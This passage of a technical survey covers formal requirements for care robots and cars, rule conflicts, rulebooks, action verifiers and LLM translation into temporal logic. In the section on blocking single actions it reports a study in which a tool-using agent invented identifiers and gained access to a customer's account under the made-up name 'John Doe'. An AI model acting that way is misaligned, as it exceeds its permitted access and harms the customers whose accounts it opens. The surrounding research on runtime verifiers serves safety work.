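Suppose the user prefers a spoken reminder in the kitchen at 12:05 to a text message in the bedroom at 12:20. The reason could be the time, the place or the medium, and each fits a different formula. More comparisons would help, but a complete ranking of 100 runs could take at least 525 yes-or-no answers, and Karagulle and colleagues found that even 50 pairs "could be overwhelming". A formula written in advance reduces the number of comparisons needed by limiting which rankings are possible. Rahmani and Fu's algorithm is guaranteed to find the right automaton only if the comparisons include enough informative ones, and a team that doesn't know the user's preferences can't easily tell whether they do.

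Karagulle and colleagues asked the stop-sign questions twice, and all the methods made worse predictions for participants whose answers were less consistent. The same paper also cites a finding that drivers tend to want an autonomous car to drive differently from how they drive themselves. A car that learned from its owner's driving could therefore copy a style that the owner dislikes as a passenger.

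An autonomous system can affect people other than the person who states the preferences. Participants in the driving study judged how a car should approach a pedestrian, but nobody asked pedestrians. In the retirement home, the manager may rank a wish for more juggling above the residents' wish to avoid the balloon act.

### Preferences after deployment

A robot can keep asking users questions while it is in use. In *Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences* (2023), 22 people on simulated drives answered questions such as whether the car should slow down or overtake. The program learned a reward function rather than a logical formula. A reward function gives behaviours a numerical value. Asking at the moment of choice makes the question concrete, but a care robot that asks too often becomes annoying.

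Charisi and colleagues note that if a rule-based system leaves parameters for the customer to set or the system to learn, engineers can verify that those parameters don't violate more general principles. For example, if users can delay the lunch reminder by up to an hour, a model checker can test in advance whether someone who needs regular meals still gets a reminder in time at every permitted setting. With weighted STL, changing the weights can't turn a violation into compliance, so the robot can update them without changing the safety formula. For a new kind of preference, engineers have to write a new formula and check it.

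### Demands that aren't preferences

A requirement shouldn't be treated as a preference if the user has no right to waive it. Karagulle and colleagues give the example of a rolling stop at a stop sign, which some drivers like but which is illegal. The car should make a full stop whatever its owner prefers. Similarly, Calinescu and colleagues treat EU data-protection law as mandatory for the home-care robot, so a user who doesn't mind being recorded can't waive duties that protect visitors.

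Researchers disagree about whether to exclude safety rules from the ordering. Rahmani and O'Kane list safety rules among the possible soft constraints, and Halder and colleagues rank even collision avoidance, placing it at the top. They argue that a vehicle has to keep operating when it can't satisfy everything. If every plan leads to a collision, a planner that treats collision avoidance as an absolute condition finds no plan, whereas one that ranks its rules can look for the least serious violation.

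As long as collision avoidance stays at the top of the order, the two approaches choose the same plan whenever a collision is avoidable, so who can change the order matters more than which approach is used. It seems reasonable to let users rearrange wishes about naps and laundry, but not move a wish above a safety rule. The next section discusses methods, such as rulebooks, for the separate problem of ordering demands from different sources, such as a traffic law and a passenger's comfort.

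## Finding and resolving conflicts between requirements

A car may be unable to satisfy both a traffic law and a passenger's wish for a smooth ride, even if each has a sensible formula. Different people usually write the requirements from different sources, so a problem may stay hidden until somebody compares the formulas. The comparison can reveal five kinds of fault.

| Fault | Meaning | Example for the home-care robot |
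|---|---|---|
| conflict | in some situation, everything the robot can do breaks a rule | one rule demands a call that another forbids |
| redundancy | removing a rule would permit nothing new | "call within four minutes of a fall" next to "call within two minutes of a fall" |
| insufficiency | the robot can obey every rule while a listed harm still happens | it postpones the lunch reminder forever |
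| over-restriction | obeying every rule makes a listed task impossible | it has to leave a fallen user it should stay with |
| unrealisability | no controller can obey the rules whatever the environment does | it has to predict when the doorbell will ring |

Redundancy sounds harmless, but if somebody later changes one of two overlapping rules and forgets the other, the two may conflict.

### Satisfiability checking

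If a satisfiability checker receives only the rules, it can satisfy every "when, then" rule by finding a day with no triggering events, such as falls, fires or mealtimes. *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking* (Feng, Townsend and colleagues, 2024) therefore adds a description of some event or behaviour to the rules.

| Fault | What the checker receives | The fault is present if |
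|---|---|---|
| a rule that always conflicts | all the rules, plus "this rule's trigger occurs" | there is no solution |
| redundancy | the other rules, plus "the robot breaks this rule" | there is no solution |
| over-restriction | all the rules, plus the desired behaviour | there is no solution |
| insufficiency | all the rules, plus the harm | there is a solution |

In one example, a robot must call for support within 10 minutes of a fall and must leave the user within 15 minutes of the call, so it must leave within 25 minutes of the fall. If the desired behaviour is to stay with the user for at least 30 minutes, the checker finds no solution, so the rules are over-restrictive. The fault is easy to miss when reading the rules because neither specifies how long the robot should stay.

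If a solution exists, the tool displays it as a sample run, such as one in which the harm happens. If none exists, the tool traces the proof of this back to the rules and highlights the words that rule out a solution. A lawyer or carer can use either result without reading any logic.

Many conflicts arise only after a particular series of events. To detect one, a tool must find a history after which *every* continuation breaks a rule, which is harder than finding a single run. Feng and colleagues simplify the search by looking for an event that must happen within a time window but is blocked for the whole window by one or more bans. Every conflict found this way is real, but the method misses what they call transitive conflicts, in which no ban directly blocks the required event.

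This method checks all the rules together, so it can find conflicts that the pairwise method of Yaman and colleagues would miss. Suppose one rule requires a call within two minutes of an alarm, a second forbids calls in the first minute, and a third forbids them in the second minute. A system can satisfy any two of these rules, but not all three.

### Realisability checking

A solution to a satisfiability problem can rely on the user, the visitors and the smoke alarm behaving in a way that suits the rules, but a robot controls only its own actions. A set of requirements is *realisable* if some controller, reacting only to what has happened so far, can obey it whatever the environment does.

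Suppose one requirement is that the robot announce visitors a minute before they ring the doorbell, and another is that it make no announcement when nobody is about to ring. If each step lasts a minute, the formulas are:

□(○bell → announce) ∧ □(announce → ○bell)

The robot can obey the first requirement alone by making an announcement every minute, and the second alone by never making one. For any series of rings, some run obeys both, so a satisfiability checker finds no contradiction. But to obey both, the robot would have to predict the rings, so the two requirements together are unrealisable. They become realisable if a camera can see visitors a minute before they reach the door and the engineers write this down as an assumption.

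A realisability checker treats the requirements as a game in which the environment tries to force a violation. For LTL, this is as hard as synthesis, whose worst-case complexity is covered in the discussion of logics. Most categories of the dressing robot's requirements failed this check. Feng and colleagues' search for conflicts partly addresses realisability. It starts from a fixed history but lets the checker choose which events follow, so it still assumes that the environment will cooperate from then on.

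### A fall and a smoke alarm

Two of the ALMI rules conflict. If the user falls and doesn't assent to a call, the robot must not call emergency support for four minutes. If the smoke alarm sounds, it must call within two minutes. Calinescu and colleagues give the ban as four minutes in their table of rules but three in their explanation of the conflict. The calculation here uses the table's figure.

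Suppose the user falls at minute 0 and refuses help.

| Alarm sounds at | Call due by | Legal moments under a four-minute ban | Legal moments under a one-minute ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| minute 0 | minute 2 | none | after minute 1 |
| minute 1 | minute 3 | none | after minute 1 |
| minute 2 | minute 4 | none | any time from minute 2 |
| minute 3 | minute 5 | after minute 4 | any time from minute 3 |
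| minute 4 | minute 6 | after minute 4 | any time from minute 4 |

An alarm at minute *a* requires the robot to call between minutes *a* and *a* + 2. The ban covers that whole period if *a* + 2 is at most 4, so the robot has no permitted time to call if the alarm sounds during the first two minutes after the fall. Calinescu and colleagues suggest shortening the ban to one minute. The deadline for any alarm after the fall is minute 2 or later, so the robot would then always have at least a minute to call.

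This repair assumes that there is one fall and that it comes before the alarm. Suppose the alarm sounds at minute 0, the robot hasn't yet called, and the user falls at minute 1.2 and refuses help. The call is due by minute 2, but the new ban lasts until minute 2.2. A robot that always calls the moment the alarm sounds avoids this conflict. But if the fall detector reports the same user on the floor again every minute, each report starts a new ban, and the robot is never allowed to call.

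Adding an exception such as "unless the smoke alarm is sounding" isn't enough on its own, because the SLEEC language evaluates exceptions at the moment of the trigger, here the fall. If the alarm starts a minute later, the four-minute ban is already in force. Combining the exception with the one-minute ban works, because any ban in force when the alarm starts ends within a minute, and no new one can begin while the alarm is sounding.

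The user pays for the shorter ban in every fall, including the great majority in which nothing is burning. A team that wanted to keep the full four minutes could write the ban in temporal logic instead:

□(refused_fall → (¬called W (alarm ∨ four_minutes_up)))

After a fall with a refusal, the robot must not call until the alarm is sounding or the four minutes are up.

### An unconscious user

The fall rule also fails when the user is unconscious. The user can't assent, so *humanAssents* is false and the robot must not call for four minutes, just when a call is most urgent. Calinescu and colleagues class this as over-restriction, because the robot's safety purpose includes getting help for somebody who doesn't respond. The rule permits a call after the four minutes, so it prevents only a prompt one, although they say that no run allows a call for an unresponsive user.

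Rewording the rule isn't enough to fix this, because the robot's original capabilities return "false" both for an unconscious user and for one who says no, and the robot should treat the two differently. The revised rule imposes the ban only if the user doesn't assent *and* a new measure, *userResponsive*, is true. To measure this, the robot needs a new capability, such as asking "Are you okay?" and using perception software to check for a response.

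If the software mistakes a voice on the television for an answer, the robot treats an unconscious user as someone who has refused. The ban now lasts only a minute, but the exception has also removed the duty to call, and no other rule restores it. If the developers used the checker to search for a run in which a user who never assents stays on the floor for an hour without a call, it would find one.

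### Nine sets of rules

Feng and colleagues tested their tool on nine systems, including an agent that treats tree diseases, software that monitors whether drivers are paying attention, and ALMI. Eight stakeholders took part: an ethicist, a lawyer, a philosopher, a psychologist, a safety analyst, and three engineers. For each system, two to five of them wrote the rules and reviewed them by hand. They then met the tool's developers, decided which of the tool's findings were real faults, and fixed those faults. The rule sets ranged from 15 rules to ALMI's 39, with 233 in total. The analysis took less than a minute per system on a laptop.

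| Fault | Confirmed | Dismissed by the stakeholders |
|---|---|---|
| a rule that always conflicts | 0 | 0 |
| conflict in particular situations | 20 | 0 |
| redundancy | 8 | 0 |
| over-restriction | 2 | 0 |
| insufficiency | 38 | 6 |

The confirmed faults add up to 68, although the paper's abstract gives 62 and its table of repairs lists 63. On any of these counts, more than half were harms that the rules failed to prevent, so omissions were more common than contradictions between rules. The stakeholders accordingly made 60% of their repairs by adding a rule and only 10% by deleting one.

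Each of the 20 conflicts involved two or three rules and depended on two or three of the 20 to 33 facts that the robot or program could measure, so it isn't surprising that a careful reading had missed them. The counts include only conflicts that remained after this manual review, and a first draft would presumably contain more.

All the stakeholders were co-authors of the paper, though none had developed the tool, and there was no comparison group. The checks for insufficiency and over-restriction cover only the harms and purposes that somebody lists. The study reports no over-restriction in the ALMI rules, whereas the later paper by Calinescu and colleagues describes the over-restriction involving the unconscious user. The rules may have changed in between, or nobody may have listed a prompt call for an unconscious person as a purpose.

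### Rewriting, exceptions and priorities

Once a tool has found a conflict, people have to decide how to resolve it. If they rewrite a rule, as with the one-minute ban, the robot can then obey every rule, and engineers can rerun the same checks to confirm this. But rewriting weakens the rule in every situation to solve a problem that may be rare.

An exception is narrower, but Troquard and colleagues point out that its wording can mislead. "The robot opens the curtains unless the user is undressed" seems to forbid opening them when the user is undressed. Logically, it only removes the duty to open them, just as "Ana attends the meeting unless she is in Rome" leaves open whether she joins remotely from there. Rule writers who want a ban have to state it after "in which case". A large rule set may also need many exceptions. ALMI's 39 rules form 741 pairs, and any pair that can conflict may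 need its own exception.

Strict priority ranks the rules, and the robot obeys the higher-ranked one when two conflict. Calinescu and colleagues do this in the robot's runtime guardrails, where a smoke alarm overrides the ban on calling. The printed rules omit this priority, so a checker that uses only those rules can report conflicts that the running robot already resolves. The Rules of the Air had the same problem, because the agent's program set a priority that was missing from its formulas. It would be better to record the priorities with the rules, so that a lawyer or carer can object to them.

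### Rulebooks

In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019), Censi, Slutsky and colleagues describe a more flexible kind of ranking, which they used for self-driving cars at the company nuTonomy. A rule is a function that gives each possible outcome a number, where zero means full compliance and larger numbers mean worse violations. A speed rule might measure the time spent above the limit, and a harm rule the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies. A *rulebook* is a set of these rules with a priority order that may leave some pairs unranked.

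Outcome x is at least as good as outcome y if, for every rule that x violates more than y does, there is a higher-ranked rule that x violates less.

Suppose a pedestrian steps into the road too close for the car to stop. The oncoming lane is empty, but a solid line separates it from the car's lane. The car has three possible paths, described here with invented figures.

| Path | Harm to people | Time across the line | Shortfall from 1 m of clearance |
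|---|---|---|---|
| brake in lane | 2 kJ | 0 s | 1 m |
| swerve narrowly | 0 kJ | 2 s | 0.5 m |
| swerve widely | 0 kJ | 4 s | 0 m |

The rulebook ranks harm above the other two rules and leaves the line and the clearance unranked against each other.

1. Compared with braking, the narrow swerve is worse on the line rule. But harm ranks higher, and the narrow swerve does less of it, so the narrow swerve is at least as good. The reverse isn't true, because braking is worse on harm and nothing ranks above harm. The narrow swerve is therefore strictly better.
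2. The wide swerve is strictly better than braking for the same reason.
3. The narrow swerve is worse than the wide one on clearance, and the wide one is worse on the line. They tie on harm, the only higher rule, so neither is at least as good as the other.

So the car must cross the line, but the rulebook doesn't determine how far. An LTL formula that forbids both hitting people and crossing solid lines is false for all three paths, so it can't be used to choose among them.

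The developers can fill the gap by ranking one rule above the other. The car swerves narrowly if the line ranks above clearance, and widely if the order is reversed. Censi and colleagues prove that adding a priority in this way never reverses a strict preference already in the rulebook. Neither does adding a new rule below all the others or merging rules of equal rank into a weighted sum. Inserting a rule higher up can reverse existing preferences, so a company that does this has to review the whole rulebook.

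### Least-violating planning

When the order is complete, a planner can work down the list. It keeps the paths with the least harm, then, among those, the paths with the least time across the line, and so on. This is called least-violating (or minimum-violation) planning, and it appeared earlier as ranked wishes in the discussion of user preferences. The car crosses the line only if that reduces the violation of something more important. Manas and colleagues describe a variant by Xiao and colleagues that groups rules of equal rank into classes and puts the classes in a complete order.

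The result depends on which paths the planner considers and how well it predicts their outcomes. If it generates only paths within the lane, the car will hit the pedestrian whatever the rulebook contains.

This kind of planning can also hide faults. A planner that never treats an outcome as infeasible would resolve the ALMI conflict by breaking the lower-ranked rule each time, and the developers might never learn that the rules conflict. Developers should check the rules for conflicts first, and have the robot log any violations that remain.

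### Who ranks the five sources

Censi and colleagues say that nationwide regulation, based on public discussion, should ideally set the priorities between conflicting rules, with developers resolving whatever the regulation leaves open. One of their examples shows why manufacturers shouldn't make this choice alone. In it, a car can either hit an object in its lane or swerve into an oncoming vehicle. Their rulebook ranks avoiding collisions for which the car is at fault above avoiding collisions that others cause, so the car stays in its lane. Because the order is strict, the same rulebook would make the car hit a pedestrian who had wrongly stepped out rather than scrape an oncoming car. They describe their examples as illustrative, not as the company's actual specification. Still, a company worried about liability has a motive to choose this order, and pedestrians have no say in it.

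Somebody has to rank individual rules and, as the ALMI rules on falls and fires showed, sometimes individual situations. Ranking whole sources, such as "safety, then law, then ethics, then security, then preferences", wouldn't work. Safety doesn't always outrank law, for example, because a car may cross a solid line to avoid a pedestrian but shouldn't run a red light to slightly lower its risk of being hit from behind.

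The authority to rank requirements could reasonably depend on who bears the risk. Regulators should rank the rules that protect strangers, who never agreed to the risk from the robot or the car. Users can rank their own preferences and decide how much privacy to give up for a faster emergency call. Engineers can estimate the consequences of each ranking, but that doesn't entitle them to choose one. Rulebooks suit this division because users and developers can add priorities later without reversing the strict preferences that regulators have fixed. As with ethical rules, though, there is still no method for agreeing on the priorities.

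### Blocking single actions

A simple way to enforce the agreed rules is to block each action that would break one. But Dantas and colleagues found in a study of tool-using agents that blocking 94% of unsafe actions left fewer than 5% of tasks completed both safely and correctly in most settings.

The original study, *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026), tested two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, in 2,970 runs of simulated customer-service tasks for an airline and a shop. In some runs, the agent acted directly. In others, the same model also served as a verifier, which checked each proposed action and returned rejected ones with a criticism. The table compares runs without a verifier with runs in which the verifier's instructions included the company's policy.

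| Model and domain | Completed, no verifier | Completed safely, no verifier | Completed, with verifier | Completed safely, with verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 0.0% | 23.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, shop | 21.2% | 0.0% | 21.5% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 0.7% | 25.3% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, shop | 4.9% | 2.6% | 5.5% | 2.9% |

The 94% applies only to GPT-OSS-20B in the shop, where the verifier rejected that share of the model's non-compliant proposals. The model completed no shop tasks safely even without a verifier, so blocking didn't cause the low rate of safe completion, but it didn't raise the rate much either.

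The 94% is also hard to reconcile with the other results. The share of shop tasks that this model completed *unsafely* barely changed, from 21.2% to 20.9%. An audit of the logs found invented or unsupported identifiers in 93.7% of its shop runs. In one run without a verifier, when a customer was reluctant to share identifying details, the agent looked up "John Doe" with a made-up postcode and gained access to an account. The verifier and the audit may have applied different standards, since Sah and colleagues note that verifiers of this kind struggle to check where an identifier came from. Sah and colleagues propose a conventional program that accepts only identifiers found earlier in the session, but haven't tested it.

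The verifier also increased the number of tokens (the units of text that a model processes) by a factor of 2.0 to 2.8. In nearly 85% of interventions, the agent failed to find a safe alternative after a rejection. More attempts would probably not have helped, because agents that received three rejections in a row got the same reason each time.

Dantas and colleagues rate the certainty of the finding as "Very Low" because it rests on this one unreplicated study. Larger models may recover better. The Lean-based monitor described under security requirements barely lowered task success on a related benchmark when it explained its refusals.

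The cases in which agents did recover suggest that a rule forbidding an action should also name a permitted next step where there is one, much as a SLEEC exception can give an alternative response. In one airline task, the agent tried to change a booking before checking who the customer was. The rejection came with an instruction to verify the customer's identity first, by passport or by email and postcode. The agent asked for those details and completed the task safely.

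## Translating with language models and checking the result

Every method so far starts from a formula that somebody has to write. A language model can translate an English sentence into a formula in seconds, so most of the remaining work is checking the formula.

A formula is *well-formed* if it follows the grammar of its logic, and *correct* if it means what the requirement's author intended. A parser can check whether a formula is well-formed, but no program can fully check whether it is correct, because the author's intention isn't available in a formal language.

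Language models can produce well-formed formulas much more often than correct ones. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification*, asked GPT-4o to translate 112 requirements for two spacecraft systems into LTL. Of the formulas it produced, 89.3% were well-formed but only 43.8% were correct. They contained 98.5% of the propositions they needed, so GPT-4o usually picked the right propositions but often combined them wrongly.

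### Ways to produce a formula

The simplest method is direct prompting, in which the user gives the model the requirement and asks for a formula. In few-shot prompting, the user adds a few worked examples.

Another method is to have the model break the requirement into parts first. In Ma and colleagues' system, Req2LTL, the language model builds a tree and an ordinary program turns the tree into a formula. For "in cooking mode, if the smoke alarm sounds, the robot eventually calls", the steps would be roughly these:

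1. The model finds the scope, which is cooking mode. The top of the tree becomes "always, if cooking, then …".
2. It splits the rest at "if" into "the smoke alarm sounds" and "the robot eventually calls".
3. It separates "eventually" from "the robot calls".
4. Only basic statements are left, so the model stops.
5. The program checks the tree and writes □(cooking → (alarm → ◇called)).

The formulas were always well-formed because the program wrote them by fixed rules. With GPT-4o, 88.4% were also correct, compared with 65.2% without the tree and 58.9% when the model had to build the whole tree from a single prompt. The tree therefore helped only when the model built it in stages. The test excluded requirements with explicit time limits because LTL has no clock, so the 88.4% doesn't apply to rules like the four-minute limit after a fall.

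A program can also block any token that could not continue a valid formula while the model is writing. *LTLGUARD* (Andresel, Mateis and colleagues, 2026) used this method with small models, which a company can run on its own computers without sending confidential requirements elsewhere. The table gives the percentage of well-formed formulas, then of correct ones, on 70 requirements.

| Model | Model alone | With grammar | With grammar and similar examples |
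|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 95.7 / 68.5 | 97.1 / 50.0 | 95.7 / 75.7 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 51.4 / 31.4 | 85.7 / 27.1 | 92.8 / 67.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 10.0 / 7.1 | 15.7 / 5.7 | 87.1 / 38.5 |
| Phi-3-Mini-4B | 47.1 / 24.2 | 55.7 / 15.7 | 90.0 / 60.0 |

"With grammar" means that the prompt contained the grammar and the program also enforced it. Under this setup, all four models produced more well-formed formulas but fewer correct ones. The grammar text in the prompt may have caused most of the drop in correct formulas, since adding it without the enforcement cut Qwen's correct formulas to 34.2%. Retrieving stored translations of similar sentences and adding them to the prompt did raise accuracy.

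Finally, a solver can check the output and send problems back to the model. LTLGuard uses one to look for contradictions between formulas. One test set contained the sentences "every request must be granted", "requests will not be granted" and "some request will be made", and the solver correctly reported a conflict. Rewording the second sentence as "no request shall be granted" led the model to write □¬request instead of □¬granted. The solver again reported a conflict, but this time because of the translation error. A solver can therefore catch some translation errors, but not a wrong formula that is consistent with the others. With another rewording, "requests are never granted", one version of the system translated each sentence correctly but joined the formulas with "or" instead of "and", which hid the conflict.

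### Comparing candidates on traces

*NEUROSTAR* (Saha, Woodlief and colleagues, 2026) describes a September 2026 system that looks for runs on which several candidate formulas disagree. The system uses LTLf, the version of LTL for finite traces.

1. Two language models, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi K2.5, each write two candidates, one with little randomness and one with more. They have to use a fixed list of propositions, and the system sends back any formula that is malformed or contains an invented proposition.
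2. A program converts each candidate into an automaton. It then finds short traces that only this candidate accepts, and others that this candidate rejects but at least one other accepts.
3. A language model judges whether the requirement allows each of these traces.
4. Each candidate's author receives the traces that its formula should newly accept or reject, along with all the candidates, and tries again.
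5. The process stops when all the candidates are equivalent, or when at least three need few changes and the best of them is close to another.

Suppose the requirement is "the robot asks before it calls", and three of the candidates are ¬called U asked, ¬called W asked, and ◇(asked ∧ ◇called).

| Trace | ¬called U asked | ¬called W asked | ◇(asked ∧ ◇called) | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the robot does nothing | false | true | false | yes |
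| it asks and never calls | true | true | false | yes |
| it calls, then asks, then calls again | false | false | true | no |

The candidate with W matches the judgement on all three traces. The one with U wrongly rejects the trace in which the robot does nothing, and the one with ◇ is wrong on all three. Saha and colleagues argue that judging a single trace is easier for a language model than writing a whole formula, which seems plausible from this example.

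The method can't detect an error that all the candidates share, because no trace separates them. Saha and colleagues accept this limitation because, in their tests, the models were much more likely to agree on a correct formula than on a wrong one. In the experiments, Kimi K2.5 both generated candidates and judged them, so it could repeat its own misreading when judging.

On two benchmarks from which the researchers had removed ambiguous sentences, 96.4% and 100% of NeuroSTAR's final formulas were correct. Ordinary few-shot prompting of the same models averaged 93.4% and 97.4%. Comparing traces therefore added about three percentage points to the accuracy the models reached with five examples alone.

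### Accuracy on harder requirements

Many benchmark sentences are short. In one of Saha and colleagues' sets, the sentences average nine words, and the four first-round candidate translations were equivalent for 86.7% of them. The candidates were equivalent for only 25.0% of the 108 sections of Virginia's driving code, which average 273 words.

There were no reference formulas for the driving code, so a program generated one of the shortest traces that violated each final formula. Two of the researchers judged whether the trace also broke the law, and a third decided when they disagreed. The trace broke the law for 89 of the 106 formulas they reviewed, or 83.9%. A formula is wrong if a trace that violates it doesn't break the law, so at least 17 formulas were wrong if the judgements were right. The 83.9% may overstate accuracy, because a formula that forbids one kind of illegal driving and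 permits ten others could easily pass.

In August 2026, Newcomb and Ochoa (*Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, 2026) tested six models on 15 ordinary industrial and university requirements from seven documents. They gave each model a prompt with two examples, ran it five times on each requirement, and judged all 450 formulas by hand.

| Model | Correct on a single attempt | At least one of five correct |
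|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.2 | 83% | 93% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 81% | 93% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 75% | 87% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 73% | 93% |
| Llama 3.3 Nemotron Super 49B | 69% | 93% |
| GPT 5-mini | 63% | 87% |

The last column is useful only if somebody can pick out the correct formula. The most common faults were leaving out part of the requirement (32 cases) and defining a proposition badly (29 cases). There were only two recorded syntax errors.

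One requirement allowed a manual override except under two conditions, which we can call e and h. Only 17% of the attempts at it were correct. A typical wrong answer was:

□((automatic ∧ ¬e ∧ ¬h) → ○override)

If e is true, the left side is false, so the implication is true whether or not the system permits an override. The formula therefore specifies when an override must be available but never forbids one. The missing part is □((e ∨ h) → ¬override). Everything in the requirement appears in the wrong formula, so a reader could easily approve it.

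These results can't be ranked against each other, because the studies used different sentences and different definitions of "correct".

| Study | Requirements | Models | Well-formed | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | 112 from spacecraft systems | GPT-4o | 100% | 88.4% |
| Andresel and colleagues | 36 "hard" benchmark sentences | Qwen2.5-14B | 97.2–100% | 50–75% |
| Saha and colleagues | short robot instructions, without ambiguous ones | Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi K2.5 | checked by the system | 96.4% |
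| Newcomb and Ochoa | 15 from ordinary documents | six models | two syntax errors in 450 | 63–83% |

Overlap between the stored examples and the test sentences can also raise a score. The system built by Andresel and colleagues scored 75% when its stored examples included close matches for 15 of the 36 test sentences, and 50% when the researchers removed those matches. Such overlap can be legitimate, since a company could reasonably store translations of its own typical requirements, but a score obtained with it doesn't predict how the system will handle a new kind of sentence.

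#### A lower figure from planning

Dantas and colleagues report that on one benchmark, only 24.8% to 34.2% of language models' translations into a planning language were correct. The lower figure is GPT-4o's score in *Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024), which tested it and several other models in July 2024 on translation into the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL). GPT-4o received no examples. Of its outputs, 96.1% were well-formed and 94.4% described a problem that a planner could solve, but only 24.8% described the problem it had been given. Earlier evaluations had often checked only whether a planner could find a plan, and GPT-4o would have scored 94.4% on that test.

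The 24.8% figure is for PDDL problem files, so it doesn't measure accuracy on temporal logic. A PDDL problem file lists objects, the facts that are true at the start and those that must be true at the end. Most of the benchmark's problems contain more than 20 such facts, and one wrong fact usually makes the file wrong. A temporal formula typically has only a few propositions, and the hard part is combining them over time. The figure also comes from GPT-4o, a 2024 model, so it doesn't describe today's best models.

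### Testing against a reference formula

Researchers usually decide whether a translation is correct by comparing it with a formula written by an expert. Scores based on overlapping text don't reliably show whether the two formulas mean the same thing. For example, ◇a ∨ ◇b and ◇(a ∨ b) look different but are equivalent, while □(alarm → ◇called) and □(called → ◇alarm) contain the same symbols but mean different things.

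Two formulas φ and ψ are equivalent if no trace satisfies one and violates the other. A program can test this by searching for a trace that satisfies φ ∧ ¬ψ or ψ ∧ ¬φ. If no such trace exists, the formulas are equivalent. Otherwise, the program finds a trace on which they differ.

The test works only if both formulas use the same propositions. If one contains *smoke* and the other *alarm*, a person has to decide whether they refer to the same thing. NeuroSTAR avoids this by giving every model the same list of propositions. Newcomb and Ochoa let the models define their own, which is closer to what an engineer faces at the start of a project but requires human judgement.

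To compare two PDDL files, Zuo and colleagues turn each one into a graph that links the facts to the objects they mention. A program adds any goal facts the files leave implicit, then checks whether the graphs have the same structure, so the files can match even if they name the objects differently.

#### When the reference is wrong

An equivalence test can't detect an error in the reference. One of Ma and colleagues' requirements concerns a navigation system that uses two modules. It must use a weighted average of their readings "unless" it switches to a single module or the GPS signal returns. With shorter names, the reference and GPT-4o's answer are:

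- Reference: □(dual → (average U (single ∨ gps)))
- GPT-4o: □((dual ∧ ¬single ∧ ¬gps) → average)

Ma and colleagues count GPT-4o's answer as wrong, partly because it has no "until". But "until" requires one of the exceptions to happen eventually. A system that correctly uses the average for the whole run therefore violates the reference, even though the English doesn't require the GPS signal to return. If the reference used "weak until" instead, it would be equivalent to GPT-4o's formula, provided that dual mode lasts until one of the exceptions occurs. So GPT-4o's answer is arguably the better one. Two annotators had translated each requirement independently and a senior engineer had reviewed the results, so even careful review can miss such problems. If other references have similar defects, the 43.8% for direct prompting is too low.

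Saha and colleagues audited four benchmarks of paired sentences and formulas. They removed 18 pairs because the reference formula was wrong, trivially true or false, or changed its meaning on finite traces. Another 60 pairs were ambiguous, such as "First go to AP1, then proceed to AP2 and stay there", where AP1 and AP2 are places. It isn't clear whether "first" forbids an earlier visit to AP2. The references allowed an earlier visit, but Saha and colleagues think the stricter reading is more natural. On one benchmark, removing the ambiguous pairs raised NeuroSTAR's score from 75.8% to 100%, so its apparent errors there came from how it read ambiguous sentences. The audit also found that 76 of the 100 test pairs in one benchmark appeared in the training data.

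An evaluation can instead accept every defensible reading, which raises Andresel and colleagues' score without overlapping examples from 50% to 63.9%. This is a fairer test of the model, but a robot has to follow one reading, and it may not be the one the user meant.

### Whether people catch the errors

If neither a solver nor a reference can settle whether a formula is correct, a person has to read it. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) studied how well students in an applied logic course and researchers who already knew LTL understood the logic. The table gives the percentage of wrong answers.

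| Group | English to LTL | LTL to English |
|---|---|---|
| 57 students, 2021 | 47% | 23% |
| 29 researchers, 2021 | 28% | 15% |
| 11 students, 2022 | 47% | 24% |

Writing formulas was the most error-prone task in every group. The later rounds partially replicated the earlier results, since the researchers and the second class of students made many of the same mistakes as the first class. This is a reason to use language models, because people who write formulas by hand also make errors. But the people who check the models' formulas may have the same misconceptions.

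The most common error in writing was to leave out an "always". For "whenever the user falls, the robot calls then or later", somebody might write fallen → ◇called instead of □(fallen → ◇called). The difference appears on this trace, whose last step repeats forever:

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| fallen | no | yes | yes |
| called | no | no | no |

Without the □, the formula applies only to step 1. The user hasn't fallen at that step, so the formula is true even though the robot never calls. With the □, the formula is false because of step 2.

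Another misconception concerns "until". Some participants thought that *alarm* U *user_out* requires the alarm to stop when the user is out. Here it doesn't stop:

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| alarm | yes | yes | yes |
| user_out | no | no | yes |

The formula is true because the alarm sounds at every step before the user gets out, and the formula doesn't restrict the alarm after that. An engineer with this misconception could approve the formula and end up with a robot whose alarm never stops. About half of the 2021 students also confused "until" with "weak until", so they would accept a run in which the user never gets out.

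#### Approving too readily

In *STL*, a study of signal temporal logic, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) asked 62 adults to check specifications for robots in a simple game of capture the flag. Each participant judged 30 cases, choosing whether the specification was valid (every plan that satisfied it would win the game), allowed a losing plan, or could not be satisfied by any plan.

Participants scored 45% on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Random guessing among three answers would score about 33%, but half of the specifications were valid, so answering "valid" every time would have scored about 50%.

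Participants usually judged valid specifications correctly but usually misjudged those that allowed a losing plan. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have stopped after finding one winning plan instead of checking whether every plan would win. This bias is worrying in a safety check, which is meant to find the bad cases.

The 13 participants familiar with formal methods were in a group that did somewhat better, but they were equally confident whether they were right or wrong. Replacing the symbols with English words or arranging the formula as a decision tree did not significantly affect accuracy, although participants preferred the words. So asking a carer to approve an English version of a formula may make the carer more comfortable without making the approval more reliable.

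The task was harder than checking whether a formula matches a sentence, because participants also had to reason about the game. They were new to the game, and the payments for correct answers were small. The result therefore doesn't show that engineers approve half of all bad formulas. But Siu and colleagues found a similar pattern when they reanalysed the data from the LTL study, where people had more trouble recognising that a trace violated a formula than that it satisfied one.

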